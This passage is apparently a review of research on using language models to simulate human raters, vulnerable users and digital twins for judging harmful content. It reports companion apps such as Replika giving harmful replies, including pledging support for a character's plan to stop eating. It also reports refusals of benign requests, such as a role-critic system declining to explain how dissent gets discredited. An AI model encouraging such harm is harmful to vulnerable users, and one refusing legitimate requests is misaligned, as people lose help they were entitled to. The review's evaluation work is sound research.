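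Training on problems with a single right answer is a more likely cause than writing out reasoning, because ordinary models did better when the researchers told them to think step by step. The effect was small for hate speech. On disputed posts, the models' average error was 23 points with no reasoning, 21 with step-by-step prompts and 22 for the reasoning models. Guessing 50% every time would have done better. It would never have been more than 17 points off, because the smaller side made up between a third and half of the raters on every post. The models couldn't have known that all the posts were disputed, but a company looking for disputed posts would face the same difficulty.

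### Do simulated groups disagree as real ones do?

Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, compared persona prompts with group-prediction prompts for judging hate speech. They used three fairly small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Nemo 12B and Qwen3 14B) and five pairs of groups, such as men and women or Christians and atheists. With the persona prompt, the model had to adopt an identity and judge whether a comment was hate speech. With the prediction prompt, it had to adopt one identity and predict whether the other group in the pair would consider the comment hate speech. The model could only answer yes or no, so it could not predict, for example, that 40% of women would object. Duan and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions for this reason.

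The first test was whether personas disagree with each other as much as real groups do. The table shows kappa between the two groups in each pair, using each human group's majority vote.

| Pair | People | Llama personas | Nemo personas | Qwen personas | Llama predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men and women** | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| **White and Black** | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
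| **Christian and atheist** | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| **Liberal and conservative** | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| **Straight and gay** | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Nemo's personas come closest to the human levels of disagreement, except on politics. Its male and female personas, for example, disagreed with each other about as often as real men and women do. But on the much larger set of comments that Piot and Parapar used to test predictions, each of Nemo's ten personas agreed with the overall human majority no more than chance would produce, with kappa slightly below zero.

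The researchers also tested whether people and personas judge differently when a comment attacks their own group, by measuring how much the group's agreement with everyone else changed. Among human raters, agreement (kappa) rose by 0.20 for Black raters when comments targeted Black people, and fell by about 0.15 for both men and women when comments targeted their own gender. Agreement also rose for Llama's Black persona, by 0.08, but none of the models followed the human pattern across all groups. These changes are hard to interpret because agreement with other raters isn't the same as sensitivity. If women noticed threats against women that other raters missed, their agreement with those raters would fall.

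Llama 3.1 matched another group's judgments much better when the prompt asked it to predict them. When it answered as a woman, its kappa with men's majority vote was 0.03, but when it predicted men's view from a woman's perspective, kappa rose to 0.43. For predictions of women's view from a man's perspective, kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.44. Most other pairs of groups improved too, but predictions of gay people's views from a straight person's perspective did not. Nemo and Qwen3 showed little consistent benefit, and their agreement with the target groups stayed close to chance.

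Knowledge of particular groups probably explains only part of Llama's improvement. Its kappa with the overall majority rose almost as much as its kappa with the group it was predicting, so the new prompt seems to have mostly fixed poor labels. The last column of the table supports this reading, since Llama's predictions for men and for women agreed with each other more than real men and women do. Piot and Parapar acknowledge that the model may be understating real differences.

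The improvement also disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, though that test covered only men and women. A company therefore can't assume a prompt that works with one model will work with a larger one from the same family. In the smaller version, replacing the one-line identity with a paragraph about a person's experiences of hateful language made predictions worse than persona answers.

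### What a good average leaves out

A model can predict a group's average judgment well and still simulate individual members badly, because the average is easier to predict. It can predict that 40% of women will object to a comment without identifying which women will. A model asked to respond as a woman, however, has to give one answer. If it responds as a typical woman would, it may say "not toxic" every time, which would imply that 0% of women object.

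The studies also set different standards. Amin and colleagues compared a model with a handful of people, whose labels are noisy. Occhipinti and colleagues compared personas with the same model without a persona, which tests whether naming the group improves the predictions. A model that could predict how toxic Americans in general find a comment, but not how women's views differ, could pass the first test and fail the second.

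Whether an average is enough depends on how a company uses it. A rule that removes any comment that 30% of a group finds toxic needs only the share who find it toxic. But that share doesn't show whether the same women object every time, or how strongly, because "toxic" and "very toxic" counted equally in the 120-comment test. A model may also make the same error on thousands of similar comments, so Amin and colleagues recommend regularly checking its estimates against human raters. They also accept that the people affected should have a direct say in some decisions, however accurate the estimate.

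Averages over many comments can hide errors on the ones that matter most. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) describes a model trained on people's past ratings to predict which comments they would want removed. It predicted each group's overall removal rate to within about one percentage point. But on the most toxic comments, it predicted gaps between groups that were about half as large as the real ones. If 90% of one group and 70% of another wanted a threat removed, such a model might predict 85% and 75%. Errors in the other direction on milder comments could keep both groups' overall rates accurate.

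## Can a model learn one person's harm judgements?

To offer personal filters, a company has to predict which members of a group will object to a comment, not just how many. A researcher studying why members disagree would need the same predictions. Models can partly predict a person's judgements from ratings that person has already given. On PluriHarms, the best models with access to a person's past ratings were off by about 20 points out of 100 when predicting new ones, compared with 26 for a model that knew nothing about the person. Age, gender, race and education add little once a model has past ratings.

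### Three ways to personalise a judge

Suppose someone has rated 100 requests to a chatbot, and a developer wants to predict how that person would rate the question about tools used in self-harm.

The developer can fine-tune a model on the ratings. Each training example combines a text, its rating and an identifier for the rater, such as an ID number. One model can learn the judgements of thousands of raters this way, but each new person requires more training.

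In-context examples require no training. The developer puts the 100 requests and the person's ratings in the prompt, adds the new request and asks for a score. The same model can serve any number of people, but it has to process all of a person's examples again for every prediction.

A developer can shorten the prompt by replacing the person's ratings with a written summary of their values. A model reads the ratings and describes what might explain them, for example that the person worries most about harm to children but tolerates questions with an academic purpose. The person can read and correct this summary, which they cannot do with a model's weights. But a summary loses detail, and may mention a concern about children without showing whether the person would rate a harmful example 60 or 95.

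### Jury learning

Researchers were training models on individual raters before ChatGPT existed. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model that predicts each rater's labels separately. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) extends this idea so that a company can choose whose views its moderation system follows.

The system works much like software that recommends films. It represents each comment, each rater and each demographic group as a list of numbers, and learns how these combine to produce a rating. The group's numbers help when a rater has labelled only a few comments, while the rater's own numbers capture how that person differs from the group.

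A company then describes the jury it wants, such as six men and six women, a third of them Black. The system samples many matching juries from the raters in its data, predicts each juror's rating and uses the median jury's verdict. When moderators of Discord and Reddit communities designed their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the system's decisions.

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, in which most people rated about 20 comments from 0 to 4. On new comments, a standard classifier missed individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Adding the rater's demographics reduced the error to 0.81, and adding an ID for each rater as well reduced it to 0.61. With the full system, the error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. For White raters, it fell from 0.87 to 0.60.

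### Demographics or an ID number?

The drop from 0.81 to 0.61 suggests that information about the individual helps a model more than information about their groups. But Gordon and colleagues didn't test an ID without demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison and also tested whether a model could predict the ratings of people who weren't in its training data. The study combined five datasets, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States.

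| What people rated | Texts | Raters | Ratings | Ratings per person (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intimacy of tweets** | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 48 |
| **Offensiveness of Reddit comments** | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 50 |
| **Politeness of emails** | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 50 |
| **Safety of chatbot conversations** | 350 | 104 | 36,050 | 350 |
| **Sentiment of tweets** | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 41 |

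Only the offensiveness and safety ratings concern harm. The safety ratings come from DICES.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on four versions of the data: text alone; text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; text with the rater's ID number; and text with all of these details. They trained the model on each version 30 times from different random starting points, which helped them tell small real differences from luck.

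In one test, models predicted how people would rate new texts when other ratings by the same people were in the training data. Giving the model each rater's demographics improved predictions on all five datasets, but giving it an ID number for each rater improved them far more, and using both was little better than using the ID alone. A smaller check with Mistral 7B, on intimacy and offensiveness, showed the same pattern.

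The other test covered raters who were absent from the training data, though the model had seen the texts. Rater IDs couldn't help here, because the model had learned nothing about the new ones. Demographics could have helped if the model had learned, for example, how older women tend to rate, but adding them to the text made almost no difference.

The scoring may have hidden a slight benefit. Orlikowski and colleagues used macro-averaged F1, which treats each point on the scale as a separate category. If someone chose 5, a prediction of 4 therefore scores no better than a prediction of 1, so the metric could miss predictions that moved slightly closer to the person's rating.

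### How a profile can act as an ID

If the model had learned a real link between demographics and ratings, it should have done better on new raters too. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that it was using demographic profiles to recognise individuals. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. If that man is strict, the model can learn to predict high ratings whenever it sees his profile, without learning anything about older Black men in general. The 17 women probably include both strict and lenient raters, so the model can learn only their average rating from their shared profile.

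To test this explanation, the researchers compared people whose profile was unique in the test data with people who had one of the most common profiles. Demographics greatly improved predictions for people with unique profiles but did not consistently improve them for people with common ones.

Alternatively, as Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge, people with rare profiles may have had unusual experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. But that wouldn't explain why demographics improved predictions so little for new raters, some of whom must also have had rare profiles.

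IDs also helped the model predict how people's ratings would differ, because it could predict a 1 for one person and a 5 for another. With IDs, its predictions for disputed texts were closer to the actual spread of ratings, as measured by earth mover's distance.

Wang and colleagues found more recent evidence that demographics do little to predict what one person finds offensive. In their three datasets, two people typically gave a text the same label 63% to 71% of the time. Belonging to the same demographic group raised that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points. They also trained four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families to predict individual labels. Average accuracy, balanced across offensive and inoffensive labels, was 58.3% without demographics and 58.0% with them. It fell to 56.5% when the models first reasoned about how the person's background might affect their reaction.

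### Why other studies found demographics useful

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same toxicity ratings as Gordon and colleagues but reached almost the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on each comment together with a short description of the rater. Including raters' demographics reduced the model's error, but including their ID numbers slightly increased it. The raters' survey asked, among other things, which kinds of site they used, whether they had been targets of toxic comments and whether they considered such comments a problem.

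| Information about the rater | Error, Gordon and colleagues | Error, Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| **ID** | not tested | 0.92 |
| **Demographics** | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| **Demographics and ID** | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| **Demographics and survey answers** | not tested | 0.69 |

Differences in how the models handled rater IDs probably explain much of the conflict. Gordon and colleagues' model learned a separate list of numbers for each rater, whereas Fleisig and colleagues added an ID to the text that RoBERTa read. A language model can't easily learn what an arbitrary number means from 20 ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues also put the ID in the text and found that it worked well, but they used a larger model and had at least twice as many ratings per person.

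The rater descriptions in Fleisig and colleagues' study could also have served as IDs. The dataset didn't identify raters, so the researchers assigned an ID to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person. Most raters in the test had also rated comments in the training data, so the model could have identified many of them from their answers, as Llama 3 apparently did with people who had unique profiles. Such detailed descriptions are also a privacy risk, because someone could use them to work out who a rater is.

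Recognition can't explain everything, though. A model that knew only a rater's race, their use of social media and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as with full demographics. On average, 31 raters shared each combination of these answers, and some combinations were far more common, so the answers couldn't have identified most raters. The answer about toxic posts was also the most useful single detail. This fits Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs about the subject of a post predict ratings better than demographics do. Orlikowski and colleagues had no information about raters' beliefs.

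Differences of about 0.1 between Fleisig and colleagues' models may partly reflect how well each training run went. When gender was the only information their model received about the rater, its error rose from 0.88 to 1.0, even though it could have learned to ignore a detail that didn't help.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tried to make better use of demographics by changing the model's structure. Their model contains several small networks, called experts, and uses two or three of them for each prediction, depending on the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. If people from similar backgrounds judge in similar ways, an expert can specialise in their judgements and learn from all their ratings together.

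This model had the lowest error on toxicity for every demographic characteristic the researchers examined, and on offensiveness for every characteristic except race. But a fine-tuned Llama model beat it on the safety ratings in DICES. Xu and colleagues conclude that their approach works best when raters disagree a lot, when demographics predict their ratings and when each demographic profile has many ratings. Raters in DICES disagree a lot, but their demographics don't predict their ratings.

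These results don't contradict those of Orlikowski and colleagues. The expert model learns about each rater as well as their demographics, and in most datasets the great majority of raters appeared in both training and testing. Its success therefore doesn't show how much the demographics contributed. Xu and colleagues did report results for raters missing from the training data, but only for the average rating of each text, which is easier to predict than individual ratings.

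Demographics may still be useful when a developer has few ratings from each person or wants to predict a group's average. But none of these studies shows that a model can use some people's demographics and ratings to predict how a new person will judge harm.

### Model scores on PluriHarms

Li and colleagues tested personalisation directly on harm ratings. They randomly split the 150 requests in PluriHarms into 100 for models to learn from and 50 for testing. All 100 participants had rated every request, so the researchers could give a model one person's ratings of the 100 requests and ask it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The table shows the average error in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

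| Model | Information about ratings | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| **Random guessing** | None | 38.6 |
| **WildGuard** | None | 36.4 |
| **GPT-4.1** | None | 26.3 |
| **GPT-4.1** | Everyone's average rating of the 100 requests | 25.4 |
| **GPT-4.1** | Summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
| **GPT-4.1** | The person's own 100 ratings | 19.6 |
| **GPT-5** | The person's own 100 ratings | 19.5 |

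Two versions of GPT-4.1 received 100 rated requests, one with average ratings and the other with the person's own. Average ratings, which show a model how people use the scale, reduced the error by only 0.9 points. The person's own ratings reduced it by a further 5.8 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from information about the individual.

WildGuard's score is poor partly because Li and colleagues treated its probability that a request is harmful as a rating of how harmful the request is. A 95% probability that a request breaks a rule against minor fraud doesn't mean the harm should be rated 95. When the researchers used WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts as ratings of 100 or 0, the error rose to 40.3, worse than random guessing.

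Personalisation can also help a specialised model. SafetyAnalyst, a small model, lists the possible harms and benefits of answering a request and combines them using adjustable weights. Its error fell from 36.1 to 31.1 when Li and colleagues fitted the weights to each person's ratings instead of to average ratings. This error is still higher than that of GPT-4.1 with no information about the people whose ratings it predicts.

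The summaries reduced GPT-4.1's error less than half as much as the raw ratings did. GPT-4.1 wrote each summary as a list of values and beliefs that could apply beyond the requests shown. Such a list may leave out how the person uses the rating scale, or exceptions that fit no general principle. Li and colleagues suggest that summaries miss some of what drives people's ratings. Better summaries might close part of the gap.

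Newer models were not consistently better. With a person's own ratings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an error of 20.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error of 20.8 and refused to answer 11% of the time. Qwen3 8B's error of 19.7 looks as good as GPT-5's, but the model gave usable answers in only 66% of cases. If the missing answers concerned the hardest requests, its true error would be higher. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't measure the strongest models of late 2026.

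### What an error of 20 points means

If a person would rate a request 50, an error of 20 points means the model predicts 30 or 70. A model with that error can distinguish requests the person sees as harmless from those they see as extremely harmful, but it can't reliably predict whether a rating falls above or below a cutoff.

Suppose a personal filter blocks every request it predicts the user would rate above 80, and its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero and average 20 points in size, which implies a standard deviation of about 25. The filter would then have a 34% chance of wrongly blocking a request the user would rate 70, and a 27% chance of letting through one the user would rate 95.

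Some of the error is probably unavoidable, because people don't always give the same answer twice. If someone rates a request 60 today and 75 next month, no model could match both ratings. Asking participants to rate some requests again would show how close a model could get.

The improvement from 26 to 20 points also doesn't show that a model has learned what worries a person. If someone rates everything 15 points higher than average, a model can predict their ratings better just by adding 15 to all its scores. A fairer benchmark would adjust a general prediction for each request by the person's average strictness. If GPT-4.1 couldn't beat that, it would have learned how strict the person was but not which subjects concerned them.

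One result suggests that models learn something about how a person judges particular subjects. When Li and colleagues gave a model only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, it predicted the person's rating of a new request better if the examples were the most similar requests than if they were chosen at random. Random examples should also reveal a person's general strictness, so the similar ones must have provided additional information. The advantage disappeared with 50 examples.

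### The cost of 100 ratings per person

At 30 seconds a rating and $15 an hour, 100 ratings take 50 minutes and cost $12.50. Li and colleagues also paid $15 an hour, and their participants typically took 65 minutes to rate all 150 requests and answer 60 survey questions, or about $16 per participant.

This could save a research project a lot of money. In the earlier example, 500 people each rated 1,000 items, for a total of $62,500 in wages. If they rated only 100 items each, wages would fall to $6,250, and a model could predict the other 900 ratings per person. With 4,000 tokens of examples in each prompt and a price of 50 cents per million tokens, those 450,000 predictions would cost $900. The total would be $7,150, about 11% of the original cost.

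The savings depend on whether the model's errors are independent. If the errors for 50 members of a group were independent, the average prediction would typically be off by only about 3.5 points (25/√50). But an error that all 50 predictions share, such as one caused by misreading a slang term, won't average out. The researchers would still have to find and pay 50 members of each group, because the model can't personalise its predictions for people who have given no ratings.

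Summarizing a person's ratings or choosing examples carefully would not have reduced the number of ratings needed. GPT-4.1 wrote its summaries from all 100 of a person's ratings, and the researchers picked the 10 or 20 most similar examples from the same 100. Both methods shorten the prompt, but collecting the ratings is the more expensive part. People could describe their own values in a few minutes, but the PluriHarms results don't show how well a model would predict ratings from such descriptions.

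Xu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B give ratings as people with various demographic profiles, then trained their expert model on these along with real ratings. This helped most on offensiveness and safety, did little for politeness and didn't help with ratings of how doctors talk to patients. Ratings from randomly chosen personas helped more than ratings from personas selected to represent different views. The extra ratings may therefore have helped mainly by giving the expert model more training data for the task, rather than by teaching it how particular people judge.

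Personal filters on a large platform are harder to justify. Collecting 100 ratings from each of a million users would cost $12.5 million at the same rate of pay, and few people would spend 50 minutes rating unpleasant posts unpaid. A platform could learn from the posts that users hide or report, but a user who scrolls past a post may have found it harmless or not read it.

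## Can simulated characters stand in for people exposed to harm?

Researchers can't safely ask everybody for ratings. If they had people with eating disorders try out a chatbot that might encourage them to skip meals, the test itself could make some of them more ill. Instead, they can use character simulation, in which a language model plays a detailed individual with a history, traits and circumstances, over one or many turns. Most studies of simulated characters check how realistic or useful they are, not whether they match the people they represent. The main exceptions are studies of digital twins, which simulate particular real people. Two large studies compared twins with their human counterparts, but neither was designed to test how people rate harmful content.

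### How researchers build a character

The simplest method is to put a backstory in the prompt. A researcher who wants a rating for the question about tools used in self-harm might describe a 34-year-old nurse whose brother once spent a month in hospital after hurting himself, and ask the model to answer as she would. The backstory includes her family's experience of self-harm, which a demographic persona would leave out.

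Researchers can also base characters on real people by interviewing them or giving them questionnaires about their personality and values. For a character with a mental illness, they can use a list of symptoms or a published case report. Characters in longer simulations may also need a memory. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes characters who lived in a simulated town and used stored experiences to answer questions. A hundred people watched replays of the characters' lives and compared how believable different versions of their answers were. The characters were fictional, so even believable answers could not be checked against those of a real counterpart.

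A simulated character can have one of three roles. It can judge content, as when a model plays a mother and decides whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable. It can play a vulnerable user and talk to a chatbot, while a person or another model judges the chatbot's replies. Or it can be a digital twin, which predicts how a particular person would answer. A digital twin has to match that person's answers to be useful, but a character that judges content can be useful even if it doesn't resemble anyone.

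### A mother and a school principal as critics

*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cast models in social roles such as mother, judge and community leader, using prompts that gave little more than the name of the role. In the main experiments, a model told to act as a mother and a school principal wrote an answer, and a critic in each role then accepted it or explained what was wrong. The model could revise its answer twice.

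The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests written to get round safety training.

| Method | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| **No added instructions** | 81.4% |
| **Roles, without critics** | 59.0% |
| **Safety principles, without critics** | 53.2% |
| **Safety principles, with critics** | 32.0% |
| **Roles, with critics** | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the critics. Without them, the roles did slightly worse than a list of safety principles, but with them they did far better. The comparison somewhat favours the roles, because the researchers tried 30 pairs of roles on another safety benchmark and kept the best, but took the principles from an existing guard model without searching for a better list.

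These results don't show that the critic judges as real mothers do, because the researchers never asked any mothers. They chose "mother" because it scored well. "Parent" scored worse, although every mother is a parent, so the score evidently depends on the wording of the role and not only on the people it describes. The benchmark also counts only unsafe answers, so a critic that rejected everything would get a perfect score. In one example, the system refused to explain how somebody might try to discredit legitimate dissent, which a mother who teaches history might well want her students to know.

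To test whether the mother critic agrees with real mothers, researchers would have to show a sample of mothers the same answers and check whether the critic matched their verdicts better than a critic with no role. It might not, because the woman persona in Occhipinti and colleagues' tests made models stricter than real women. A company may still want a strict critic, but it should also test the critic on harmless requests.

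### The same advice for different users

A researcher can also describe the person who will receive the answer, without giving the judge a role to play. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and it suggests eating slightly less and exercising several times a week. That advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

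Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, use this example to introduce an experiment on health and financial advice. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advising wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might combine debt, chronic illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that mentioned none of this. OpenAI's o3 model then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for particular clients. These are the average scores across the three chatbots:

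| Advice | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Health** | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| **Financial** | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The judge seems to have used the clients' circumstances rather than simply becoming stricter when given a profile, since scores rose for the least vulnerable clients. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the judge was a model and the researchers did not check its scores against those of experts. It may have lowered scores too much for profiles that listed several obvious risks. The clients were also imaginary, so there was no record of anybody following the advice and coming to harm.

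In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the client to the question, so that the chatbots could adapt their advice. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the scores the judge gave when it didn't know who was asking. The researchers added either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they were most likely to mention. The two lists largely overlapped, and scores did not differ significantly between them.

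### Nine invented users of a companion app

Real users reveal their circumstances gradually, if at all, so some researchers have characters hold whole conversations. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner, this way. Eight of the nine characters were men and women with depression, anxiety, PTSD or an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men who often blame women for their lack of a partner.

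Three language models wrote candidate descriptions of each character, and a clinical psychologist picked the best. Gemini 2.5 Flash then played the characters. Each character exchanged 40 introductory messages with Replika before moving on to risky scenarios. There were 25 scenarios in total. Another program scored every message for consistency with the character and the scenario, and sent back any that scored too low to be rewritten.

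GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when characters with eating disorders wanted to compensate for having eaten. One character planned to eat nothing the next day, and Replika promised to support the plan "no matter what". GPT-5 found no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.ai, another companion app, 35.7% of replies were harmful.

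These real replies show that widely used apps can encourage dangerous behaviour. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such replies, so the results don't measure how often this happens to real users. The 62.5% figure also seems to come from only two conversations, one with the male character and one with the female.

GPT-5's labels are another weak point. They matched the researchers' own on 86.8% of 250 replies, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, as in the full set, a judge that labeled every reply harmless would have matched on about 85%.

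Juneja and Lomidze had Gemini fill in standard symptom questionnaires in character, and every character scored in the severe or clinical range for its condition. This shows that Gemini can give answers that fit depression. But the characters were not compared with real users, and neither the scores nor the psychologist's choice between written descriptions shows whether a depressed person would send Replika the same messages. Juneja and Lomidze accept that the characters can't fully capture lived experience, and describe the method as a stress test.

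### Patients built from case reports

Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) based the simulated patients in *SimAI*, published in November, more closely on real ones. They had GPT-5 expand each of 516 published psychotherapy case reports into six patient profiles. One model turns a profile into a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside triggers. In such a network, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about a problem, which increases isolation and so makes the anxiety worse. A second model plays the patient. During training, the first model tried to reconstruct the network from the patient's conversations, and the second learned to produce conversations that made the reconstruction more accurate. Some links start out hidden, and the patient may reveal them only when prompted by something in the conversation.

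Thirty mental health professionals and trainees compared SimAI with three other systems. Each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they said they had expertise in treating, then interviewed each system's simulation of that patient for 15 minutes without knowing which system produced it. SimAI scored highest for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and resemblance (4.47). One participant praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb", when it played a severely depressed patient. It scored 3.87 for staying in role, below the top score of 4.47.

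This is better evidence of realism than the companion-app study has, because people with relevant training spoke to the characters. But they could compare the characters only with their own idea of such a patient. They might rate a character that fits a stereotype of depression highly and find an accurate simulation of an unusual patient unconvincing. The model playing the patient was also first trained to converse using 423 conversations between two language models, not recordings of therapy. The researchers say their results don't establish that the networks match what drives real patients' behaviour.

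They also used 42 simulated users to test how chatbots respond to signs of psychosis and related risks in long conversations. GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. Some of the failures resembled those that experts had found by playing vulnerable users. A ranking like this depends less on realism than a harm rate does, because every chatbot is tested with the same simulator. It could still be wrong if one chatbot responds well to simulated users but badly to real ones.

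### Characters fade in long conversations

A simulated patient is useful in a long test only if its character stays consistent. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, play fictional characters such as the vampire Lestat for more than 100 rounds of conversation. A model judge scored how well they maintained the character's knowledge and style, and whether they broke character.

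All three scores fell over time, and the models' answers became more like those they gave without a character. The decline was steeper when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when they asked the character about itself. Lack of room for the text did not cause the decline, because even the longest conversations fit within the models' context windows. Models playing a character were at first more willing than usual to answer harmful requests, but this difference shrank as the conversation went on.

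If simulated patients fade in the same way, they may become calmer and more reasonable than real ones, which would make a chatbot tested on them look safer than it is. This is a guess, because the characters in this study answered questions and did not bring problems of their own. They were also fictional, so the researchers could compare them only with descriptions, not with real people.

Most chatbot conversations are far shorter than a hundred rounds, but characters may become less convincing well before that point. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4's rating for human-likeness fell from 51% after three turns to 13.3% after 20. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may stay convincing for longer.

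Checking every message, as in the Replika study, probably slows the decline. But the checker compares each message with the character's description, which makes the character consistent, though not necessarily realistic. A real person's mood and story can change a lot during a conversation.

### Digital twins and the people they copy

A digital twin simulates a real person, so researchers can ask that person the same questions. Park, Zou and colleagues did this with 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and completed personality tests and other measures. Two weeks later they repeated everything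 except the interview. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the twins, which were not given the answers they had to predict.

| Basis for predicting a person's survey answers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| **Random guessing** | 35.0% |
| **The most common answer in the sample** | 59.3% |
| **Demographics** | 60.4% |
| **Interview** | 69.4% |
| **Interview and other survey answers** | 72.8% |
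| **The person's own answers two weeks later** | 79.5% |

Predicting answers from demographics was barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview raised accuracy by nine percentage points, and a random fifth of it was enough for most of that gain. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3.5 27B, on other participants' interviews and answers raised accuracy to 75.2%. But even with all the extra information, the twins predicted choices in games played for real money no better than the sample average did.

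An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the twins were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers two weeks later, not that they gave the right answer 85% of the time. On that scale, the newer interview-based twins score 87% (69.4 / 79.5). Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so the scale makes even a poor method look good.

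*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results. The study used twins built from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people who each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring algorithms, and gave the twins the same questions.

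| Information given to the model | Average error (share of the scale) | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Random answers, no model** | 37.1% | 0.001 |
| **Nothing about the person** | 26.6% | 0.080 |
| **Demographics** | 25.4% | 0.145 |
| **Over 500 of the person's answers** | 25.2% | 0.197 |

The 500 answers reduced the error by only 0.2 points compared with demographics alone, and the difference was not significant. They helped the twins predict which people would give higher answers, but the correlation was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

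Part of the conflict probably comes from what the twins had to predict. Park and colleagues removed interview questions that duplicated survey items, but the interviews still contained the answers to about 10% of the items and gave a basis for inferring about 40%. The new studies by Peng and colleagues often had little to do with the original 500 questions. Differences between the models may also have contributed. To check whether their twins merely repeated the model's default answers, Park and colleagues compared them with a simulation of nobody in particular. The most detailed twins agreed with that simulation 64% of the time and with their human counterparts 73% of the time. After collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that sells simulations of people.

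### Group averages and judgements of harm

In the study by Peng and colleagues, averaging the twins' answers often failed to cancel out their errors about individual people. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. In terms of squared error, the twins' average was about as accurate as the average from a survey of eight people (1/0.35² ≈ 8).

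The most detailed twins in Park and colleagues' study were off by 0.16 standard deviations, about the same error as a survey of 40 people. Twins based on demographics alone were off by 0.31. But the researchers paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of tests, or about $63,000 in total. That expense makes sense only if they can reuse the twins for many different questions.

Averages can also hide a distorted spread of opinion. The detailed twins' answers varied 13% less than people's, and the twins exaggerated the effects of experiments by a factor of about five. A researcher who relied on them might conclude that a warning label changes how people see a post when it has little effect.

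One of the five experiments tested how people's judgements of harm depend on whether they think somebody intended it. But it compared average responses to two versions of a story, which doesn't show whether a twin can predict its human counterpart's rating of a post. The experiment had also already been published, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that researchers often can't tell whether a commercial model saw classic tasks in training. Of the outcomes that Peng and colleagues highlight, the closest to perceived harm is whether people would share misinformation, which doesn't measure how harmful they find it.

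The PluriHarms results are more relevant, although they didn't involve twins built from life stories. Giving GPT-4.1 a person's own harm ratings clearly improved its predictions, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins, given 500 answers on other subjects, were barely more accurate than twins given only demographics. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but together the results suggest that a twin meant to judge harm should start from the person's past judgements of harm. An interview might also help, for instance by revealing that the person's brother had been in hospital, but neither twin study tested whether such details improve predictions of harm ratings.

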